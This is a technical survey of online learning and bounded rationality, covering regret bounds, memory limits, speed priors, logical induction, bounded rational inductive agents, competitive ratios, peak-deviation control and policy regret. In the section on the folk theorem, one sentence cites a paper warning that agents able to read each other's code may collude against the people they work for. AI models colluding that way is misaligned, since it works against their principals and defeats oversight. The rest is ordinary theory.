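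For all 100-bit programs, the oracle thus reduces the computation from infeasible to very large, of order 10^15, but for million-bit programs √N is still 2^500,000. Hazan and Koren's algorithm is also faster than Hedge but needs more data. Its average regret is about N^(1/4)/√T, so reaching 1% average regret against all 100-bit programs takes about 10^19 rounds, compared with 350,000 for Hedge.

These bounds apply to experts without structure. When the losses are linear or convex, the total time is often polynomial in log N. Smoothed inputs also make it possible to avoid these bounds, and the algorithm of Voitovych and colleagues for that setting relies on such an oracle.

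### Limited memory

Hedge stores a weight for every expert, which is impossible with 10^30 experts. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) proves that an average regret of δ over T rounds requires memory of order n/(δ²T), where n is the number of experts. With a million experts, Hedge can reach an average regret of 1% after 69,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, any learner that matches this needs memory for about 145,000 numbers. For the same regret over a million rounds, the lower bound drops to 10,000, so a learner may be able to save memory by using more data.

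*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) gives the first algorithm that achieves sublinear regret on arbitrary loss sequences with much less memory than n. It also proves that no algorithm can do this against a strong adversary who adapts to the learner. Its algorithm tracks only a small, changing set of experts. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) refines this approach and obtains regret of about T^(1/(1+δ)) with memory n^δ, where δ is now between 0 and 1 and sets the trade-off. With memory √n, for example, regret grows as T^(2/3).

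According to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), this line of work culminated in an algorithm with regret of about √(nT) and memory that grows only as a power of log n. Regret under bandit feedback grows at the same rate, so a learner with this little memory needs roughly as much data as one that sees only the loss of the expert it chooses in each round. With a million experts, either learner needs about 10 billion rounds to bring its average regret down to 1%.

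If the experts are programs, the learner can instead store the history and recompute their past advice, rerunning the programs one after another and keeping only the best score so far. Memory then grows with the length of the history rather than with 2^l, but the computation takes even longer than before. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) points out that storing every day's results saves no memory when T is large, and leaves better trade-offs for structured experts as an open problem.

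### Speed priors

A learner can avoid fixing a time limit in advance by giving slow programs less weight, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 with his speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant in which a program of length |p| that takes t steps to print the data has weight 2^(−|p|)/t. Halving a program's speed reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. By the mixture bound, the learner's total log loss on data that the program generates is at most |p| + log₂ t bits. For a 100-bit program that takes 10^12 steps to print a million symbols, the bound is about 140 bits, of which only about 40 come from the running time.

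Filan and colleagues also cover random data from any distribution that an efficient program can estimate. If a predictor that knows the distribution has expected loss L over n symbols, the learner's expected loss is at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher, where D grows as log n. When L is zero, the learner makes only a logarithmic number of errors. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they prove a logarithmic bound only for data without randomness.

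Unlike Solomonoff induction, these predictors are computable, but the best known methods take exponential time in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Polynomial time is impossible for both, because an efficient approximation would be wrong in every round on the sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, and the loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence.

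The hidden-seed argument is compatible with a theorem in the paper that seems to contradict it. If an efficient program p generates the data, computing the predictions of Schmidhuber's prior on that data takes only polynomial time. But the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which counts as a constant in the polynomial bound because it doesn't depend on the length of the data. For a program that contains a 256-bit seed, this factor is at least 2^512, or about 10^154.

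The exponential factor is harmless only for very short programs. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Vovk for comparator programs whose length grows logarithmically with the length of the data. The number of such programs is polynomial in the length of the data, so an efficient predictor can match them all if it fixes the limits on length and time beforehand. For a million rounds, these programs are about 20 bits long.

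### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian observe that a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, can't exist in any non-trivial environment because computing takes time. A chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long will lose on the clock. The paper calls an agent bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility over a stated distribution of environments.

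Some program always meets this standard, because a machine can hold only finitely many. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2^26) candidates, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one. They find the best program in simpler cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The machine runs them in some order and acts on the best result it has when time runs out. If the deadline is always 10 seconds, it should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, running the slowest procedure alone gives an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other order does better.

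Unlike AIXItl, a bounded-optimal agent never has to outperform programs that its machine couldn't run, and it doesn't have to prove anything about itself. But the designer has to know the distribution of environments and find the best program for it. This still requires a search through 2^l programs, now done before the agent starts, and for most real tasks nobody knows how to do it.

Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors, as complexity theory does. On sufficiently hard problems, the program must do as well as the best program for the original machine, but it may run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They construct programs that meet this standard whatever the time pressure. The standard's usefulness depends on the size of the factor, since AIXItl's 2^l also counts as a constant because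 it doesn't grow with the number of cycles.

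## What can be promised about questions too costly to compute?

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that standard decision theory prescribes only calculating the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is the sure 0.6, but the theory can't justify it. This is because probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Any provable fact about pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian is as sure of every digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

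Bounded optimality avoids the problem by setting a standard only for the finished program, which the designer must find. Two later theories set standards for how an agent learns over an endless series of such questions when it eventually sees some of the answers.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities as prices on a stock market. Their definition has four parts.

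- A deductive process is a growing list of proved statements. On day n it could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement on every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.
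- A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a floor but no ceiling. This covers its net worth on every day, under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the list so far.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Prices that meet it form a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the statement enters the list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, given the list so far, could still be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, and the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without end. The trader never risked more than $4.50, so it exploits the market.

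Some statements refer to the market itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would have no price at which it stopped trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

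They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds more traders to a single fund, sets a budget for each, and gives traders further down the list smaller shares, much like the prior weights in a mixture. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the fund would too, and these prices prevent that.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, explains informally why such prices are reasonable. If an efficient method could find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader could use it to make money. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for any n. If its price on day n repeatedly fell below 95 cents, a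 trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, collect at least 5 cents of profit and repeat, never risking more than $1. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes far longer than n days.

The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits of pi too far out to compute in time. This assumes that 7s make up a tenth of those digits and that no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common.

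### How the criterion differs from a regret bound

A regret bound is a numerical limit on how far a learner can fall behind each comparator, such as the constant that *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives for the mixture of all computable predictors. The logical induction criterion has no such numerical limit. A trader may win a million dollars from the market as long as its winnings eventually stop growing. The market would still meet the criterion even if its prices were nonsense for the first billion days.

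The criterion is stricter in another respect. Sublinear regret allows the total gap to grow without bound, for example as √T, but a trader violates the criterion if its winnings grow without bound, however slowly, while its risk stays bounded. A trader can also wait for a price it can show is wrong, whereas the comparators in a standard regret bound must predict in every round.

Nobody can add a general deadline afterwards either. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable statement, the day after which its price stays above 99 cents, the day after which it stays above 99.9 cents, and so on. A computer could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. It would eventually find one or the other, because the price of an unprovable statement never converges to $1. No such decision procedure exists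 for arithmetic, so Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the formula doesn't exist either.

### When the answers come later and later

Hedge's regret bound assumes that each round's losses arrive at the end of that round. An agent that predicts ever larger computations may have to wait longer and longer for the results. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that average regret can be a poor measure of a forecaster under such delays.

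In their example, a forecaster predicts the first of a series of fair coins once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on, and sees the result of each coin only after making all its predictions about it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 per prediction, or about 278 over the 1,111 predictions for the first four coins. If the fourth coin lands heads, a gambler who is always certain of heads loses at most 111, all on the first three coins. The best possible forecaster then has a regret of at least about 167, or 15% of the number of predictions.

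The same thing happens after every later coin that lands heads, because the latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions so far. If the comparator class also contains a gambler who is certain of tails, no forecaster can bring its average regret to zero. Regret is averaged over predictions, and the first 1,111 predictions depend on only four independent coin flips.

This affects calibration too. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a series of statements in ever larger groups, where the statements in each group are all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit of pi. A good reasoner might price a billion statements in a row at 50 cents and see all of them turn out true, even though 50 cents was the right price for each.

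Any fixed schedule for reducing the weight of later predictions fails on a series whose groups grow fast enough. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare two forecasters only on predictions that were each made after the previous one's answer was known. Their algorithm, EvOp, follows the forecaster with the best worst-case score in these comparisons. On any subsequence of questions where some forecaster on the list is optimal, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. In the coin example, 1.1 million predictions yield at most seven usable comparisons. Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call their time bounds weak "is an understatement", and they leave the case where every forecaster is imperfect to future work.

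Delays aren't always this harmful. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can handle unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate to the amount of outstanding feedback. This helps when that amount stays small compared with the number of rounds, but just before each coin's result arrives, feedback is outstanding for nine tenths of all rounds.

A logical inductor can correct its prices on related statements even if those statements are never settled. If a proof shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved, a trader who bought ten shares of each at 20 and 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10. For decisions, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that earlier examples covered only questions that get settled at a fixed point. Its own example asks whether an infinite grid of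 black and white squares has a column that is entirely black. Checking ever larger windows of the grid doesn't help, because every finite window can contain a column that is black within that window even if no column is black all the way.

### Bounded rational inductive agents

An agent has to turn its probabilities into actions. Oesterheld and colleagues consider maximizing expected reward using a logical inductor's probabilities, but this fails because it is hard to judge what would happen after actions the agent doesn't take. Their theory therefore uses only the rewards the agent receives.

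In each round, the agent sees a set of options, chooses one, and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends one of these options and promises a specific reward for choosing it. A bounded rational inductive agent meets two requirements.

1. It does not overestimate in the long run, which means that the limit of its average estimate minus its average reward is not above zero.
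2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. On these tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall towards minus infinity in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose every round offers a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet on a new remote digit of pi that pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Whenever the agent tests the first hypothesis, it gets exactly 0.6, so it can never accumulate evidence against it. The agent's own estimate must then be at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds, and since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must reach 0.6. The second hypothesis falls short of its promise by an average of 0.4 per test, so the agent may reject it, but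 only if it keeps testing it forever. These tests must become rare, because each earns 0.1 less on average than the sure option.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids its promise or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again. For example, the i-th hypothesis on the list could get 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the boastful hypothesis is first and the honest one second, the agent then tests the boastful one about 60 times in the first million rounds, and about nine more times for every tenfold increase in rounds.

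The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It seems to need far less computation than AIXItl, which runs 2^l programs in every cycle, because it adds hypotheses gradually. If the i-th hypothesis joins after round i, the last of the 100-bit programs doesn't make its first bid until about round 10^30.

The result for lotteries generalizes the pi example. If some option pays a random amount with a known average μ, the agent's long-run average reward is at least μ. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises slightly less than μ would exceed its promises on infinitely many tests, so the agent couldn't justify rejecting it. The same holds for pseudorandom payoffs if no rule within the agent's computing power picks out rounds where the average differs from μ. An agent that chooses between a varying sure payment and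 a remote binary digit of pi therefore learns to bet on the digit when the payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not use regret as their criterion because it depends on the rewards of options the agent did not take, as well as the reward it earned. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two options, and both pay more if it is likely to take the first. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, the first pays 1/4 + p/2 and the second pays 1/4 + 3p/4. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimized regret would therefore always take the second option and earn a third of what it could have earned from the first.

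The folk theorem covers two such agents that repeatedly play a game against each other, each trying to maximize only its current reward. In the long run, each gets at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. For any pattern of play that gives both more than this, some pair of such agents settles arbitrarily close to it. For example, the agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other gets 0. By contrast, Oesterheld and colleagues note that agents that minimize regret necessarily end up defecting.

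Cooperation is stable here because the proof schedules tests of defection only in occasional rounds when the other agent defects too, so hypotheses that recommend defection earn 0.2 and fail. Defecting alone in an ordinary round would have earned 1, but the agents never try it. The theorem doesn't predict cooperation, because it also allows agents that end up with barely more than 0.2. Cooperation also isn't always desirable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests logical induction as a way to estimate whether another agent will cooperate, but warns that agents able to read each other's code may collude against the people they work for.

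### Limits for a safe agent

An agent that makes one decision per second for 30 years makes about a billion decisions. Both criteria allow all of them to be bad, because they restrict only what happens in the limit.

A particular algorithm can do better than the criterion requires, but the auction can be very slow. Suppose the agent has settled on a hypothesis that delivers 0.5, and the tenth hypothesis on the list would deliver 0.6. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to accumulate enough to outbid the current one. An allowance that shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n reduces the wait to about 660 rounds, but the agent's total overestimation can then grow as √n.

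The second requirement creates a different problem. For any action that a program can name, some hypothesis recommends that action in every round and promises the maximum reward of 1. The agent has to keep testing all these hypotheses, even those that have failed every test so far, unless its own estimates reach 1. Logical induction has no such requirement because it only sets prices and doesn't act.

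Both papers describe their work as an account of ideal rationality rather than a design. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They argue that their criterion captures part of good reasoning because it implies ten other properties that philosophers and logicians have asked for, such as consistent beliefs in the limit and trust in one's own future beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give the right odds for a single bet, such as one on Goldbach's conjecture, and that one must settle for agents that learn in the limit.

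This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about speed, since a standard of good reasoning can be useful before anyone has a fast way to meet it. It doesn't answer the complaint about testing, because the endless tests are part of the ideal and a faster algorithm would have to carry them out too. Even one test may be unacceptable where an action can do permanent damage.

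## Should performance be compared by difference, by ratio or by the worst moment?

The regret bounds so far limit the difference between two totals, so paying $10 instead of $1 gives the same regret as paying $10,009 instead of $10,000. Dividing one total by the other distinguishes these cases. Totals also don't show whether a loss came in small amounts or all at once, and scoring a learner by its worst moment addresses this.

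### Renting or buying skis

An online algorithm has to make decisions while its input is still arriving. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, defines its competitive ratio as the largest value, over all possible inputs, of

(cost of the algorithm) / (lowest possible cost for someone who knew the whole input in advance).

A ratio of 1 is perfect. The definition usually ignores any fixed extra cost that becomes negligible as the totals grow.

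In the standard example, which MIT's *Competitive Analysis* (2006) uses for teaching, a skier doesn't know how many more days they will ski, because they may tire of the sport or break a leg. Suppose skis cost $1 a day to rent and $10 to buy. With hindsight, the best plan costs $1 per day of skiing or $10 in total, whichever is lower. A skier following a deterministic rule rents until a chosen day, then buys if they are still skiing. The worst outcome is that the day they buy is also the last day they ski.

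| Buys on day | Cost if skiing ends that day | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $1 | 10 |
| 5 | $14 | $5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | $18 | $9 | 2 |
| 10 | $19 | $10 | 1.9 |
| 11 | $20 | $10 | 2 |
| 20 | $29 | $10 | 2.9 |

The best rule is to buy on day 10, when the total rent would otherwise reach the purchase price. If skis cost b days' rent, the best deterministic ratio is 2 − 1/b, which is just under 2 when b is large.

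A skier who picks the buying day at random can do better, as long as the length of the season doesn't depend on the draw. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* gives ratios approaching e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. If we measure time so that the total rent reaches the purchase price at time 1, the skier should buy before time t with probability (e^t − 1)/(e − 1). The expected cost is then exactly e/(e − 1) times the best cost for every season length.

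These ratios assume that the skier knows nothing about the season. In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, Kim and Fan (2026) let the skier follow a forecast of unknown quality but restrict the buying day to a safe range. With a price of $10 and a range from day 5 to day 20, the ratio is at most 2.9, however bad the forecast. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026) finds that one kind of random signal about the season lowers the best ratios to about 1.478 for deterministic rules and 1.438 for randomized ones.

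### Giving the comparator a smaller cache

In other problems, such as caching, the ratio is so large that we learn almost nothing from it. A computer's fast memory, the cache, holds only k pages of data. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache (a page fault), the computer has to fetch it from slow memory and evict another page. With hindsight, the best page to evict is the one whose next request is furthest in the future. A common online rule, least recently used (LRU), evicts the page that has gone longest without a request.

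Suppose the cache holds 100 pages and the program uses 101. For any deterministic rule, an adversary can keep requesting the one page missing from the cache, which causes a fault every time. The hindsight rule faults at most once per 100 requests. So no deterministic rule can have a ratio below 100, and LRU's ratio is exactly 100. LRU works well in practice, and Roughgarden considers this result absurdly pessimistic because it suggests that a fault rate of 100% is unavoidable and that a larger cache makes online rules worse.

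Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*, get a more useful result by giving the hindsight rule a smaller cache. If LRU has k pages and the hindsight rule has h, the ratio is k/(k − h + 1). With k = 100, the ratio falls from 100 when the caches are equal to 9.1 when h = 90 and 1.96 when h = 50.

The proof cuts the requests into blocks that each contain 100 different pages. LRU faults at most once per page in a block, and so at most 100 times, because it won't evict a page until 100 others have been requested. The proof counts the comparator's faults from just after the first request of a block through the first request of the next. In this stretch the program requests 100 pages other than the one it has just used. The comparator's cache starts with that page and at most 49 others, so it faults at least 51 times. The ratio of the two bounds is 100/51,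 or about 1.96. Sleator and Tarjan also prove that no deterministic online rule can guarantee a lower ratio against the smaller cache.

To use this result, a designer can find the cache size at which the hindsight rule would perform acceptably and then build a cache twice as large. Roughgarden warns that matching the optimum helps only if the optimum is good. If the hindsight rule with 50 pages faults on 40% of requests, LRU with 100 pages may fault on 78% of them without violating the bound.

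Some rules do well even against an unrestricted comparator. Suppose a program searches a list from the front, and reaching the i-th item takes i steps. Sleator and Tarjan prove that if the program moves each item it finds to the front, its searches take at most about twice the total steps of any other method, even one that knows all future requests. Earlier theory, which assumed independent random requests, favoured swapping the item with the one just ahead of it. If a list has 1,000 items and requests alternate between the last two, this rule keeps swapping those two at the end of the list, and each search takes about 1,000 steps. With both items at the front, searches would average 1.5 steps. Moving items to the front had also worked better in practice, so here the worst-case ratio was a better guide than the average-case theory.

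### Why regret usually takes a fixed comparator

Regret usually compares the learner with the best fixed choice, while the competitive ratio compares it with the best sequence of choices. The best sequence is often too strong a comparator when performance is measured by difference. If the task is to predict coin flips, some sequence of predictions is right every time, while the learner is wrong half the time, so the difference in mistakes grows linearly with the number of flips. A ratio doesn't help in this case, because the best sequence makes no mistakes and the ratio would divide by zero.

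Ratios stay finite in paging because the learner sees each request before responding, and because cache changes count against the comparator too. A fixed comparator would make little sense in paging, because a cache whose contents never change is of little use to a program that moves between tasks.

*A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) proves that no algorithm can have both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio in a problem where the learner chooses a point in every round, such as the number of servers to run in a data centre. The cost of each round is a function of the chosen point plus the distance from the previous point. The result holds even if the point is a single number, the function is linear and the learner randomizes.

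In a simple example, a learner chooses a point between 0 and 1 in each round. In odd rounds, the loss is 0 at point 0 and 200 at point 1. In even rounds these values are swapped, and the loss is always linear between the two ends. Moving from one end to the other adds a penalty of 1. By the usual conventions, regret counts the loss at the point the learner chose before seeing that round's losses, and ignores the movement penalty. The competitive ratio counts the loss at the point the learner chooses after seeing them, and includes the movement penalty.

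A learner that always moves to the point that had zero loss in the latest round incurs a loss of only 1 per round under the second convention, which is the best possible. But it is always at the wrong end when the next loss arrives, so under the first convention it incurs 200 per round. Staying at the midpoint would have incurred 100, so its regret is 100 per round. A learner that stays at the midpoint has no regret, but its competitive ratio is 100. Mixing the two strategies or anticipating the next loss doesn't avoid the conflict. Since the 200 can be made arbitrarily large, no constant competitive ratio is compatible with sublinear regret.

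Much of the conflict in this example comes from the difference in timing. Andrew and colleagues argue that the conflict remains when both measures use the same timing and include the cost of moving, but their proof covers only learners whose regret is never negative in any segment of the run. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) later gave an algorithm that satisfies both kinds of bound at once for problems with finitely many states. The algorithm's cost is at most the competitive ratio times the best cost, plus a constant. Its regret over T rounds against any sequence with s changes is of order √(sT), up to logarithmic factors and the largest cost of a move. The conflict between regret and ratio is therefore weaker when the learner can see each cost before moving.

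Under the usual conventions, a designer can still trade competitive ratio against regret. For points on a line, Andrew and colleagues give an algorithm with a competitive ratio of 1 + θ and regret of order T/θ, for any θ between 1 and √T. Ignoring constants, raising the ratio from 11 to 101 lowers the average regret per round from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Scoring a controller by its worst moment

Both measures add up costs over the whole run. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, shows how misleading this can be for safety, using a control problem that is simple enough to solve exactly:

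x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t.

Here x_t is the system's deviation from its target in round t, u_t is the controller's correction, and w_t is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that an adversary chooses. The number a is constant, but the controller knows only that it lies between −D and D. The system starts at 0, and the controller's score is the peak, which is the largest deviation in either direction over all rounds.

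A controller that knew a would set u_t = −a x_t. This cancels everything except the latest disturbance, so the peak would be 1. Ho proves that the best peak a controller can guarantee without knowing a is exactly 1 + D. With D = 5, this peak is 6, and the adversary can force it in two steps.

1. The first disturbance moves the system from 0 to 1. Since 0 times anything is 0, this reveals nothing about a.
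2. The controller applies some correction u. Either a = 5 or a = −5 pushes the system in the same direction as u, and the adversary adds a disturbance of 1 in that direction. The deviation is then 5 + |u| + 1, which is at least 6.

The best controller tracks the interval of values of a that are consistent with the data and acts as if the midpoint were the true value. At first the interval runs from −5 to 5 and the midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing and the deviation can reach 6. A jump from 1 to 6 is possible only if a = 5, so the data then determine a exactly and the deviation never exceeds 1 again. Deliberate experiments raise the peak. If the controller starts with a test push of size 1, the adversary can bring the deviation to 2 before a multiplies it, and the peak is at least 11.

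Ho then computes regret against a controller that knows a. Suppose a mistake is any round with a deviation above 1.1, so that the informed controller makes none. We take the midpoint controller and add a large push in rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring the round number each time and increasing the size of the push without limit. The disturbance is small compared with the large deviation that follows a push, so a is easy to measure, and each push causes at most three mistakes before the system is back under control. The number of pushes in T rounds is of order log log T, and so is the regret, which is at most a constant plus three per push.

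This controller's peak deviation is unbounded. For example, pushes of 132, 1,320, 13,200 and 132,000 can drive the deviation to 132,000 within the first million rounds while adding at most 12 mistakes.

The midpoint controller has the best possible peak, but it can have linear regret if the cost of a round is the size of the deviation. Suppose D = 5, a = 1, the first disturbance is 1/6 and all later ones are 0. The deviation goes to 1/6 and stays there because a = 1. Since disturbances can be as large as 1, this is consistent with any a between −5 and 7, so the controller learns nothing about a and keeps doing nothing. The informed controller removes the deviation after one round. The midpoint controller's regret is therefore (T − 1)/(D + 1), which is 1,999/6, or about 333, after 2,000 rounds. Yet its deviation never exceeds 1/6, while a single disturbance can cause a deviation of 1 even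 when a is known.

If the rounds between pushes double each time and the pushes grow in proportion to the square root of the round number, the controller with pushes has lower regret on this second cost. The ranking of the two controllers then depends on the measure:

| Measure (D = 5) | Midpoint controller | With growing pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst peak | 6 | unbounded |
| Regret, counting mistakes | bounded | order log T |
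| Regret, adding up deviations | at least (T − 1)/6 | order √T |

Averaging makes rare disasters look small. A deviation of 1,000 in round one million adds only 0.001 to the average, and in a count of mistakes it adds one, just as a deviation of 1.2 would. Regret makes caution look bad because the comparator is chosen with knowledge of a. The cautious controller leaves a small deviation in place because it can't safely investigate it, and this adds to its regret in every round. A total of 333 is a real loss if every unit of deviation wastes fuel, but it doesn't matter if only large deviations do damage.

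Scoring by the peak also has a weakness, because a system that stays at 6 forever gets the same score as one that touches 6 once. Ho's exact results apply only to one dimension, with perfect measurements and unpenalized corrections of any size. Ho conjectures that the best peak in n dimensions grows roughly as D^n. The case against experiments depends on scoring by the peak, and Ho notes that the best controller may experiment when the score is a sum of squared costs.

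Even the best guaranteed peak may be too high. If the system breaks irreparably at a deviation of 5, no controller can guarantee its survival when D = 5. The designer would have to narrow the range of a before switching the system on. With D = 3, the guaranteed peak is 4, which is below the breaking point.

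## Would the comparator have faced the same world?

A comparison by difference, ratio or peak needs a score for the comparator. In external regret, this score comes from the learner's record of events. This is harmless for rain forecasts, which don't change the weather. But an opponent, customer or user may react to the learner, and the record then contains only their reactions to what the learner did.

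### Tit for Tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds against Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

A learner that always defects against Tit for Tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999. Tit for Tat cooperates once and then defects 999 times. The learner's external regret is zero, because no strategy does better than always defecting against that fixed list of moves. But a learner that always cooperated with Tit for Tat would have earned 3 in every round.

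| Learner | Total payoff | Best fixed action on its own record | External regret | Shortfall against the better constant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1,004 | defect: 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | defect: 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Hedge ends up defecting too. Defecting scores at least 1 point more than cooperating, whatever Tit for Tat does in that round, so Hedge puts less weight on cooperation after every round. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1 and the best learning rate for 1,000 rounds, Hedge cooperates less than 1% of the time after round 310, and its regret bound holds throughout.

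### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a measure that counts the adversary's reactions. Write f_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the loss in round t if the learner's actions so far are x_1 to x_t, and X_1, X_2, … for the actions it really took. Compared with always taking action y,

external regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)

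policy regret = Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y).

In both cases the regret is the expected difference for the best choice of y. The last column of the table above is policy regret. If the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, policy regret and external regret are equal. Otherwise, external regret is based on a situation that can't arise, in which the learner plays y but the adversary reacts to the learner's real actions.

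A learner can even lower its external regret by doing badly. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, suppose some action always makes the adversary give every action the maximum loss in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, its external regret stops growing because all its competitors do equally badly.

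Against Tit for Tat, no learner can keep both policy regret and external regret sublinear. Sublinear policy regret requires the learner to cooperate in almost every round, and each of those rounds adds 2 to its external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

Low policy regret is much harder to guarantee than low external regret. A learner with two actions must start with one of them, say y, with probability at least 1/2. An adversary with unlimited memory can set the loss to 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and to 0 otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 5,000, while always playing the other action would have led to zero loss. So no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary. The learner's external regret here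 is zero because both actions have the same loss in every round.

Limiting the adversary's memory removes this obstacle. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. (Tit for Tat has m = 1.) Arora and colleagues then take any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives the average loss as if the batch had been a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary reacts exactly as it would if the learner had always played that action. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the new one is at most

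τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For a standard bandit algorithm with two actions and m = 1, the best batch length over a million rounds is about 74 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then about 40,000, or 4% per round, whereas the same algorithm's bound on external regret is 0.3% per round. The policy regret bound grows as T^(2/3). In a batch of 74 rounds against Tit for Tat, cooperating averages at least 2.95 per round and defecting at most 1.06, so the learner can see that cooperating has the higher payoff. This works because the learner uses only payoffs it received. If it used the record to fill in the other action's payoff, defecting would still look better.

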